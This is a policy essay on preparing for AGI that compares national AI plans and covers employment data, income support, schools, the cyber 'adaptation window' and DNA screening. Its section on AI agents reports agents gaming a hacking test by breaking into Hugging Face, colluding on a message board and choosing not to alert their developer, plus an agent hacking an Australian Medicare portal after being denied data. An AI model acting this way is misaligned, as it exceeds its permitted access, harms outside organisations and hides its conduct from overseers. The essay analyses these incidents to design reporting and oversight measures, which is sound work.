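Some parts of preparing for AGI are more like replacing cryptography, though. A welfare ministry can upgrade its computer system to handle five times as many claims, which would help whether the unemployment came from AGI, a weaker AI system or an ordinary recession. The ministry doesn't need a competitor's cooperation or an accurate forecast to do this. A roadmap should probably start with this kind of work, because the evidence from cryptography supports it best.

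### How five AI plans score

None of the five plans below is a full roadmap. They come from three governments, a research organisation and an advocacy group, and they have different purposes. RAND Europe's proposal, for example, is a plan for producing a study, so its scores show how well the study is planned. The Center for Humane Technology's scores are based on its published summary.

| Element | Japan's second Basic Plan | China's "AI Plus" | US AI Action Plan | RAND Europe's proposal | Center for Humane Technology |
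|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Partly: benchmarks still to come | Yes: adoption rates | Partly: "dominance" is hard to check | Yes: a report on three questions | Partly: seven principles |
| Starting point | Partly: a widening gap, without figures | No | No | Yes: a detailed assessment of Europe | Partly: problems, few figures |
| Dated steps | No | Partly: targets for three years | No | Partly: six months for the report | No |
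| Dependencies | Partly: job measures follow surveys | No | No | Partly: study before action | Partly: no clear order |
| Responsible bodies | Yes: lead ministries | Partly: one coordinator | Partly: no lead agency for AI risks | Yes: Commission President and lead author | No |
| Budget | No | No | No | No | No |
| Revision | Yes: yearly in principle | No | No | No | No |
| Main purpose | Spread AI | Spread AI | Spread AI and lead in it | Prepare and compete | Limit harm |
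| AGI by name | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Among the governments, Japan comes closest to having a roadmap. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) names the ministries responsible for each measure and usually marks one as the lead. A headquarters under the Prime Minister, which includes the whole cabinet, tracks progress. The government intends to revise the plan about once a year, but it adopted the first plan in December 2025 and had a second by July 2026 because AI agents had changed the situation so much.

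The measures are much vaguer. Ministries are to "promote", "support" or "examine" things, usually without a deadline, so it would be hard to show that one had failed. The government has promised benchmarks but did not include them. A footnote projects about 100 trillion yen of public and private investment in AI applications, robots and semiconductors by the 2040 financial year, but this forecast does not give ministries money for measures such as retraining courses.

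China's plan has the clearest numerical targets. In August 2025 the State Council set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of new AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 it wants China to have entered a new stage as an "intelligent" economy and society. The national planning commission coordinates the work. It is easy to hold officials to the adoption targets, but they may measure the wrong thing, since a phone with a built-in AI assistant might count even if its owner never used the assistant.

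The US AI Action Plan recommends many actions for federal agencies. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, broadly approves of the plan, but *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (CNAS, 2025) calls it "a high-level blueprint" and finds that many of its initiatives still need legal authority, detailed rules and dedicated funding. CNAS wants the government to make its Center for AI Standards and Innovation the lead agency for AI risks and fund it properly. It also recommends contingency plans for different AI emergencies and regular reports to Congress. These proposals would bring the plan considerably closer to a roadmap by adding a responsible body, some of the budget and a reason to revise the plan.

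Negele and colleagues at RAND Europe assess the starting point most thoroughly. They find, for example, that Europe has only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the leaders. They want an independent lead author with high political standing and technical credibility to deliver an AGI Preparedness Report, ideally within six months. The lead author would then present it at a dedicated event for the European Council, where national leaders meet. They ask for resources but don't specify an amount in their recommendations.

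The proposal deliberately calls for a report instead of a list of actions. This is reasonable if nobody yet knows which actions would work, and a six-month study is short enough to be worthwhile even if AGI arrives in 2028. But the study could easily end up like the genome project's ethics research, which was good but which no office had a duty to act on. A presentation to national leaders would attract attention for a week or two. The Commission could improve the proposal with little effort by deciding in advance who must reply to the report, and by when.

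The Center for Humane Technology, an American group that campaigns for safer technology, released *The AI Roadmap* in April 2026. The roadmap's seven principles include a duty of care for AI companies, protection for meaningful work and internationally agreed limits on AI. The full report adds steps for putting each principle into practice through social norms, laws and product design.

In the podcast *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, the group's policy analyst Pete Furlong explains how these fit together. Changing norms increases public demand for laws, laws give companies a reason to design safer products, and safer products change what people expect. This is a plausible account of how reform happens, and it fits the history of smoking fairly well. But because each step depends on another, a legislator would still have to decide where to begin.

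No plan has its own budget, and this may be the most revealing gap. Governments can announce an outcome at almost no cost, but they have to take money from something else to pay for it. Annual budgets may fund some of these measures separately, but the plans don't show which ones a ministry would keep if it could afford only half of them.

### Spreading AI and absorbing it

The three government plans are mainly about getting more people and firms to use AI. Japan wants to be "the most AI-friendly country in the world" and has given 180,000 public employees access to a government AI system. A plan to absorb AI safely would have different measures of success, such as whether injured people get compensation, whether trainees still learn their professions, and whether public services can continue when an AI system fails.

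These goals can conflict. A government that rewards ministries for adoption gives them a reason to buy AI before settling who is responsible for it. A country could also meet a 90 per cent adoption target and still run short of senior lawyers.

There is still a good argument for spreading AI before writing the rules for it. Officials who use AI every day will probably write better rules than officials who have only read about it, and Japan's government explicitly wants people to learn by trying. That seems right for uses where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as summarising a meeting. For decisions about someone's welfare payments or medical treatment, the rules should come first, because an official who is still learning could harm people who never agreed to that risk.

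Japan's plan includes some work on absorption as well as promotion. The Cabinet Office has to study who is responsible when AI causes damage, and lead surveys of which jobs AI replaces and which it assists. The government also plans to expand advice services for people harmed by AI. CNAS argues that managing risks in this way also helps adoption, since a serious accident could turn the public against AI, as nuclear accidents did with nuclear power.

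RAND Europe's proposal is the only one that explicitly plans for AGI. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in 2025 that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. Yet Negele and colleagues found that the European Union's existing AI strategies were too fragmented to deal with AGI.

A plan can be useful without using the term "AGI", especially one revised every year. Japan's government already discusses AI that helps to create AI, and agents that run whole operations. But its plan assumes that people will keep responsibility for decisions and that workers can retrain for jobs in which AI assists them. AGI could undermine both assumptions. If AI did most desk work better and more cheaply than people, even a successful retraining programme might prepare workers for jobs that had disappeared by the time they finished.

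Governments could check whether their existing plans would still work after AGI without agreeing on when it will arrive. The ministry responsible for a plan would work out whether each measure would still help if AI could do most cognitive work, and what would replace it if not. Clear liability rules would probably still help, but many training schemes would need an alternative, such as income support. The ministry could do this at the next yearly revision, which would leave some time to change the measures that AGI would make useless.

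## What a roadmap must cover: work, income and education

Most adults live on wages, and schools prepare children to earn them. A roadmap for AGI therefore has to cover what happens to jobs, how people would live if they could no longer earn enough, and what children should learn in the meantime. The evidence is fairly good on jobs and thin on schools. Evidence on income is mostly indirect, because no country has ever had an economy in which machines did most of the work. In each area, a government needs a warning sign it can measure and a response prepared before the sign appears.

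### Work: can young people still get a first job?

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy are too far apart to plan around. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) contrasts two of them. In 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years. Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Employment records are a better guide, and their most urgent use is to find out whether young people can still get the jobs in which they would learn a profession.

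#### American payrolls

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. The main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The study ranks occupations by "exposure", or how much of the work a language model could in principle speed up, and divides them into five groups.

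Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. If employment in the exposed jobs had grown as fast as in the others, they would have 110 young workers for every 100 in 2022. They have 89, a shortfall of 19 per cent, up from 15 per cent a year earlier.

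Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall, and total employment at these firms grew by 6 per cent. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had. The decline was steepest in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI, and the researchers found no similar decline where people mainly use AI to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused this. When they account for how many graduates work in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups falls from 18 percentage points to 9. Graduate jobs may have been declining for some other reason, or AI may be best at what people learn at university. Exposed occupations had also been declining relative to the others since mid-2020, before ChatGPT existed. But that earlier decline only reversed a pandemic boom, while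 the decline since November 2022 has taken them well below their pre-pandemic position. ADP's clients are also not typical employers. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in ADP's records but only about 2 in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

#### Danish records

Humlum and Vestergaard had data on who was using AI, which the American study lacked. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations including accountants, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared people who had adopted chatbots with similar people who had not, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

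Chatbots had almost no effect on their users' pay or hours, and the data rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent. This held even for people who used chatbots every day. Users earned more than other workers, but they had done so before chatbots existed. Users' work changed more than their pay. About 17 per cent of those at workplaces with chatbot initiatives had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI produced.

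Like the American researchers, Humlum and Vestergaard found that young workers' employment had declined in exposed occupations. But the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't. They calculated that adoption could explain less than a quarter of the fall in young workers' share of employment (at most 0.14 of about 0.6 points).

#### How both results can hold

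The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because both find fewer young people in exposed jobs and little change for the average worker. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the American sample, so even a large fall in their employment barely changes the average.

The disagreement is about whether AI is responsible, and the dates of the data may explain part of it. The Danish data end in December 2024, before AI agents could do a day's work alone, and the American gap has widened since. Employers may also act on what they expect AI to do. A bank that thinks AI will do its junior analysts' work in two years might leave posts empty now, even if nobody there uses a chatbot. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would miss this, as Humlum and Vestergaard recognise.

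Exposure is also a poor predictor of AI use. In *Beyond Exposure*, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) find that it explains only 14 per cent of the variation in AI adoption between occupations. A model that also includes the costs and output of AI relative to those of workers explains almost 60 per cent. Some young people in the "exposed" groups may therefore be in occupations where AI is hardly used.

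Newer studies confirm the decline but do not establish its cause. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds in administrative records that early-career employment fell by 12 per cent over ten quarters in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI. Hiring dropped as soon as ChatGPT appeared. This timing counts against the theory that AI was replacing people, because few firms could have reorganised their work so quickly. Nervousness among employers or an unrelated cause would explain it better. Monetary policy may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline.

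Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, applied the same test to earlier downturns. Young people's employment in exposed industries has recently fallen by about 16 per cent relative to older workers and other jobs. The equivalent falls were about 15 per cent after the 2001 recession and about 18 per cent after the 2008–09 recession, neither of which involved generative AI. But older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs then, which does not seem to have happened this time.

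Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but were not looking for one. This is compatible with the payroll data, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop counts as employed. A government that tracked only the unemployment rate would therefore miss graduates who have jobs but are not learning the professions they trained for.

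AI probably explains some of the decline, but nobody can yet say how much. The cheapest way to find out would be for other countries to copy the Danish method by asking employers about their use of AI every year and linking the answers to payroll records. In the meantime, governments could support first jobs whatever is causing the decline. For example, they could charge every large employer in a profession a training levy and refund it to those that take on trainees. That would deal with the problem of firms hiring people their rivals have trained instead of training anyone themselves.

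### Income: what if wages stop doing the job?

Most people get their share of what a country produces by working for wages, which employers pay because they need workers. If AI can do a job equally well, no employer has much reason to pay a person more than the AI costs. Suppose an AI system can do a clerk's job for $40,000 a year. If the cost falls fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for a fixed task, the same job will cost $625 a year three years later. The clerk then has to find work that AI can't do or live on something other than wages.

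A few firms are already making this kind of substitution. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) finds that the firms most exposed to AI, which had spent heavily on online marketplaces, spent about three cents on AI for each dollar of labour they replaced. The paper warns that this does not mean AI will replace labour in the economy as a whole. In the past, when machines made some work cheaper, people spent the savings on other things, which created jobs there. This could continue with AGI for as long as people remain better at some important tasks, and those tasks might pay very well, but it becomes harder to rely on as there are fewer such tasks.

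A country could become much richer while most of its people became poorer. If output doubles but the share that goes to wages falls from 60 to 20 per cent, total wages fall by a third. The share of national income paid to workers is therefore a better warning sign than average pay, which can rise when firms stop hiring low-paid juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost no change in base pay while employment among young people was falling.

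#### Four ways to replace lost wages

Wage insurance pays workers part of the difference in pay when they lose a job and take a lower-paid one. A worker who goes from $50,000 a year to $40,000 might receive half the gap, or $5,000 a year. The United States ran such a scheme for workers over 50 who had lost their jobs to foreign trade, with a limit of $10,000 over two years. Wage insurance suits a period when people can still find work but at lower pay. It does nothing for graduates who never got a first job, and so far they are the people AI is most likely to have hurt.

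Taxes on capital or computing would raise money from those who gain from AI. Governments now depend heavily on taxing wages, so if AI replaced workers, they would lose revenue just as more people needed help. A tax on profits falls on successful owners, but companies can often move profits abroad on paper. A tax on computing is harder to avoid because data centres are large and easy to find. But it would charge a hospital looking for cancer drugs as much as a company replacing its call centre, and companies could build new data centres in countries without the tax.

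Neither tax could yet replace wages if it fell only on AI companies. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 265 million American adults would cost around $3.2 trillion a year. If the government took all of the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July 2026, each adult would get about $31 a month. That amount would grow if AI took over much of the economy, so legislators could pass a tax now with a rate that rises as wages fall as a share of national income.

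Under public ownership, a state fund holds shares and pays the returns to citizens. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. A fund has to buy its shares before they become valuable, so this is the most urgent of the income measures. However, a government with a large stake in AI companies would lose money by slowing them down. A fund that owned a little of every company in the stock market would reduce this conflict of interest but not remove it.

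Cash transfers are the simplest measure, and researchers have tested them the most. From 2017 to 2018 Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month with no conditions. Recipients reported greater well-being and worked slightly more than a comparison group, though another reform during the trial makes the effect on work hard to interpret. In an American trial run by the research group OpenResearch, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked one to two fewer hours a week than people who received $50 a month.

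These results are reassuring about people's behaviour, but they provide little evidence about an economy in which everyone gets the money. The participants lived among people who still worked and paid taxes, so the trials could not affect wages or rents. The participants also knew the payments would end, which is a good reason not to give up a career. In a large trial in Kenya that measured the effect on whole villages, prices rose by only about 0.1 per cent. But donors abroad provided the money, whereas a country that replaced wages with such payments would have to raise it from its own economy.

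The trials also mainly test whether people who receive free money still choose to work. After AGI, there might be little paid work to choose. Secure payments would then matter more, because if a government cut them, the people who depended on them could no longer respond by withholding their labour.

A finance ministry could prepare for several of these futures at modest cost. It could build a system able to pay every adult within a month, and commit to reviewing taxes and transfers if the wage share fell by, say, three percentage points in two years. The right threshold is debatable, because the wage share also moves for reasons unrelated to AI. But if the ministry set one in advance, it would at least have to explain any decision not to act when the threshold was crossed.

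### Education: schools adopted AI before anyone knew if it helped

Schools have to decide what children should still learn to do without AI, and which uses of AI help them learn it. New York City, the largest US school district, tried to answer the second question in September 2026, eight days before term, by announcing a one-year "pause" on students' use of generative AI up to eighth grade, when children are about 13. The pause covers about 600,000 children, with exceptions for pupils who have disabilities or are learning English (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*). Los Angeles, the second-largest district, announced a moratorium for all students the same month (Education Week).

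New York's teachers may still use approved AI tools to plan lessons and translate materials, but they may not use AI to grade work or counsel students in crisis, according to Taitt in *No AI until high school*. Parents' groups had campaigned for a moratorium, and more than half of the City Council had asked officials to stop expanding AI in classrooms.

By then schools were already using AI. Officials said they were disabling AI features in 38 software programs but did not name the programs. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that they had little hard data on how much AI schools were using. The city therefore removed the technology without knowing what effect it had had.

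Officials would not have found a clear answer in the existing research. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford review published in November 2026, found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect, up from 20 in a March review. Five of the new studies looked at students in American schools, a group for which the March review had found none.

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, the earlier review by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), explains why good studies matter here. Students did better at mathematics practice, programming and writing while they had AI, but the results were mixed when researchers tested them without it. A school that looked only at homework marks would conclude that AI was working well, even if its pupils were learning nothing. Tutoring programs that explain each step looked more promising than general chatbots that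 give the answer.

Summaries of the research can mislead too. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit of 39 papers that pooled the results of earlier studies. All 39 favoured AI, but the auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed. There is better evidence that AI saves teachers time, but Meltzer (2026), in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know*, reports that students can lose motivation when they learn that a teacher used AI.

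New York's pause seems reasonable for young children. A year without AI tutors probably does them little harm, and the city can reverse the decision. But because the pause covers every school, the city will have no similar schools to compare and will learn little from it. When it ends, the city could allow a tutoring program in a random half of the schools that want it, then have pupils in all of those schools take a test without AI at the end of the year. It could extend the tutoring if pupils in the schools with the program did better, and drop it if they did worse.

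It is harder to say what pupils should learn for a world with AGI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found tentative evidence that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge from experience. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal knowledge, though this link disappears after allowing for how many graduates work in them. If the link is real, schools and universities should send students into workplaces earlier. That would be difficult if employers were cutting junior jobs at the same time, so an education ministry cannot plan this alone.

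### A worked entry: entry-level office work

Here is how one entry in an American roadmap might look. The thresholds and sums are illustrative.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Shortfall in employment of 22–25-year-olds in exposed office jobs, compared with less exposed jobs |
| First threshold | 15 per cent for six months |
| First response | $20,000 towards the first year's pay of each of 50,000 extra trainees, costing $1 billion a year |
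| Second threshold | 25 per cent, plus evidence that firms using AI have cut junior hiring more than other firms |
| Second response | A training levy on large employers, refunded to those who take on trainees |
| Responsible body | The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the figure; the Secretary of Labor must act within 60 days or explain why not |
| Review | 1 July 2027, then every six months |

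The government would not have to invent the indicator, because the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* already publishes live employment trends by experience and exposure to AI, using ADP's data. But the entry has to name its source, because the choice of data can determine whether a threshold for action is met. ADP's records show a 19 per cent shortfall for exposed jobs in general, so if office jobs are similar, the country has already crossed the first threshold. The Census Bureau paper's figure of 12 per cent, which covers an earlier period and a different measure, is below it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics should therefore build a public series from administrative records and use ADP's figures until that series is ready.

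The first threshold applies whatever the cause. Meng and Chen's results suggest that a bad recession could also trigger it, which is acceptable because young people need traineeships then too. The levy is a bigger intervention and makes sense mainly if AI is changing how firms hire, so it requires evidence about firms that use AI. A Danish-style survey would have to start now to collect that evidence.

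Congress would also have to pass the levy before anyone needed it, with the threshold written into the law. The shortfall grew by four percentage points in the 11 months to June 2026. At that rate it would reach 25 per cent in late 2027, and a bill introduced then could take years to pass.

Employers might claim the subsidy for people they would have hired anyway, so the department should pay only for trainees beyond a firm's usual number. AI may also learn the senior work before the trainees do. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that even robust findings about today's models could quickly become obsolete, so the reviews come every six months. Once the first trainees have finished, each review should include a count of how many have an office job a year later. If fewer than half do, the department should stop paying for traineeships and spend the money on income support.

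## What a roadmap must cover: security, AI agents and public institutions

A roadmap needs separate warning signs for problems that do damage at different speeds. A government can usually watch unemployment rise for months before it has to act. It has less time to respond to a model that helps people break into hospital computer systems, and it may not notice if its own offices gradually stop depending on the public.

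### Security: how long defenders have

New AI abilities usually appear first in closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. The developer can watch for misuse, ban customers and withdraw the model. Some months later, another developer typically releases an open-weight model that is about as good. Anyone can download it, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

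The time between these two releases is the adaptation window. Defenders who can use the closed model have that long to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use the same abilities unmonitored.

In 2026, several groups estimated the length of the window. The most detailed study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates for both hacking and general ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates the gap in general ability from test scores.

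| Estimate | Ability | How far open-weight models lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | General | 93 days (best American model: 177 days) |

AISI tested the models on 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. One of the models was GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On the short tasks, it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the long attack, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap between open-weight and closed models had been 6 to 10 months. The US government's CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of a closed model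 from February.

Epoch AI's October figure comes from different tests, so it does not show that the window has widened again. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders. Its results are therefore better evidence of how the models compare with each other than of what they could do to a well-protected bank.

Raschka's 93 days is the time from a closed model's release to the day he did the calculation. The best open-weight model in December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched that closed model, but its weights had already been public for 29 days. Defenders therefore had only 64 days before anyone could download a model of that quality. A planner should use the 64-day figure, since the 93-day figure grows every day until a better open-weight model appears.

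Attacks may also get cheaper once the window closes. One long attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. An attacker with $1,000 could try 11 times with a closed model or about 840 times with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Safeguards did little to prevent this. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in one evaluation. AISI stresses that open-weight models also have benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, and researchers need access to the weights for some kinds of safety work.

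#### Repairing software

Suppose a security team uses a new closed model to find a hole in the software that runs hospital scanners. Finding the hole takes a week and writing the fix takes another. The manufacturer tests the fix for six weeks, and hospitals need 13 weeks to install it because they can't switch off all their scanners at once. The whole process takes 21 weeks, about four weeks longer than a four-month window.

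AI can greatly speed up the first two steps, as it did for Linux. But even if those steps took no time, the hospitals in this example would still finish two weeks late. A roadmap should therefore concentrate on testing and installation, which depend on staff, maintenance contracts and old equipment.

Once a security fix is public, developers may have less time to get it to users. Open-source developers often publish the repaired code before users receive the update, and an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. A software project that used to wait a few weeks between publishing a fix and shipping it now has a good reason to do both on the same day.

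In October 2026, several Australian government websites went offline for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). People can tolerate losing a website for a day, but a hospital or power station can't shut down for that long, so it should be among the first to get new updates and the money to install them.

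#### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories often order DNA from specialist companies. A careful company checks who the customer is and compares the order with known dangerous sequences. These checks protect people even if a criminal has an AI model with no safeguards. This is useful because CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

Researchers have tested this defence and found serious gaps. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 companies filled their disguised orders for parts of the 1918 influenza virus. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign harmful proteins, without making any of them. Screening programs missed many of the redesigned versions.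 The researchers told the programs' makers about the problem before publishing, and the updated programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

They found the weakness, repaired most of it in private and then told everyone, which is how defenders should use an adaptation window. But the repair works only at DNA suppliers that install it. If 95 per cent of companies screened perfectly, a criminal could still order from the other 5 per cent. Every supplier therefore has to screen, which probably requires a law, and passing one can easily take longer than the window lasts.

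#### What has been tested

Few measures for making society more resilient have been tested as directly as these. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", a version of Collingridge's dilemma in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work. In a foreword to the same work, India's technology minister writes that frameworks for managing AI risk have few quantitative benchmarks and significant gaps in their evidence.

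The DNA tests suggest a partial solution, because they were inexpensive and didn't require a disaster. A government could send harmless disguised orders to every supplier twice a year and publish the share that each one catches. For software, it could measure how many days the slowest tenth of hospitals take to install an urgent update and compare that with AISI's latest estimate of the window. If those hospitals take 120 days and the window is 64, the health ministry would know that they need to install updates at least 56 days sooner.

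The ministry could also ask for a longer window. Raschka points out that developers may reach a given score with private models before they release anything. A developer that gave hospitals' security teams access 60 days before release would nearly double a 64-day window, to 124 days. This is a small version of the ordering claim and one of the easiest to defend, because it delays a single product by two months for a purpose that people can check. It also resembles the staged access that Bernardi and colleagues recommend. Early access works less well if a competitor releases an equally capable model without waiting.

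### AI agents: two break-ins

The adaptation window gives organisations time to prepare only if danger begins when a developer releases a model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers while the company was still training and testing the agents, so those organisations had no such time.

In July the agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. OpenAI had given them a test of hacking skills, and they tried to score highly in ways the testers had not intended. About 1,200 agents worked together through an improvised message board, and 700 of them took part in the attack, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. The attack lasted several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

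The agents often acknowledged in their messages that hacking real companies had nothing to do with the assignment, but most continued. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and none did. Any plan that relies on one agent to report another should account for this result, although it comes from a single incident with one company's models.

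The investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety group, had six days on OpenAI's premises. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments.

#### How long Australia waited

A month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It did so after failing to get non-public data from an Australian agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

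| Date | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office has been told | 92 |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The company had emailed its warning to an address for public tip-offs, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it should have responded better.

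The table shows three failures that need different remedies. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done, a delay that better monitoring could shorten. It then took at least 29 days to tell anyone outside the company, and a legal deadline could shorten that delay. The Australian government took another nine days to inform its own leaders, which it could fix itself with a staffed telephone line and a list of whom to call.

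#### What the reporting laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the deadline is 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

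If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, equivalent Australian rules would have required it to tell the government by 27 August under California's deadline, or by 15 August under New York's. But neither deadline starts until the developer knows about the incident. A company that monitors its agents badly can comply with both laws and still report an incident long after it happens, so developers need a duty to monitor their agents as well as a duty to report.

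The Medicare breach would probably not have counted as a critical incident in California anyway. The law's definition covers deaths, injuries, and models that deceive their developers in ways that materially increase the risk of catastrophe. An agent copying some files from a statistics portal is far less serious. Small incidents are useful because they reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt, which is why airlines have reported near misses for decades. Under both laws, the report also goes to an American state, which has no obvious duty to pass it on to the Australian government.

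Australia is considering a wider rule. The *Rapid review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Prime Minister's department, recommends considering mandatory, time-bound reporting that includes misaligned behaviour and hacking by agents. The government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it rapidly, and expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

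A wide rule might bring in thousands of reports of trivial oddities, since OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs. A regulator with 20 staff would learn little from 10,000 reports a month. It could instead ask for a full report within 72 hours whenever an agent gets into somebody else's system without permission, and a monthly count of everything else.

#### Who answers for an agent

Reporting laws don't determine who is to blame. Criminal liability often depends on what a person intended or knew, and apparently nobody at OpenAI intended its agent to break into Medicare. When a journalist asked Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had technically broken no law, he did not answer directly.

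The Australian review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would not have to prove intent, and companies would have a reason to monitor their agents before something goes wrong. Courts would still have to decide which steps are reasonable for a technology that changes every few months, so the offence would work much better alongside published safety standards that the government updates often.

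#### Infrastructure for agents

Both break-ins exposed practical gaps as well as legal ones. A website's owner could not look up who was responsible for an agent, or switch the agent off. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared technical systems and rules to fill gaps like these. The paper compares this infrastructure to HTTPS, the protocol that lets a browser check that it has reached the right website and keeps the connection private. Just as HTTPS is part of the internet rather than any single website, the infrastructure would sit outside the agents.

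It has three functions: attribution, which connects an agent's actions to a person or company; shaping how agents deal with other agents, people and websites; and detecting and undoing harm. The table applies some of the tools for these functions to an ordinary case, in which a small firm's agent orders 10,000 chairs instead of ten.

| Tool | How it works | What it does about the chairs |
|---|---|---|
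| Agent ID | Identifies the agent and carries information about it | The furniture shop sees which agent placed the order |
| Identity binding | Ties the agent to a legally responsible person or firm | The shop knows whom to bill or sue |
| Certification | Vouches for the agent's behaviour or properties | The shop accepts large orders only from certified agents |
| Oversight layer | Lets a person or program intervene before an action | The firm's manager has to approve orders above $5,000 |
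| Incident reporting | Collects reports of harm from agents and people | The developer learns that other firms have had the same problem |
| Rollback | Reverses an agent's actions | The shop cancels the order and returns the money |

These tools suit agents that follow the rules but make mistakes. They are weaker against agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, because an agent that breaks into a computer can hardly be relied on to identify itself. And while a rollback can cancel an order, it can't undo the theft of data.

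IDs could still help indirectly. If most honest agents carried one, a website could give unidentified visitors less access and watch them more closely. People would lose some privacy, because they might have to prove that they are not agents. A government could limit this loss by asking for IDs only where an agent can spend money, change records or request sensitive data.

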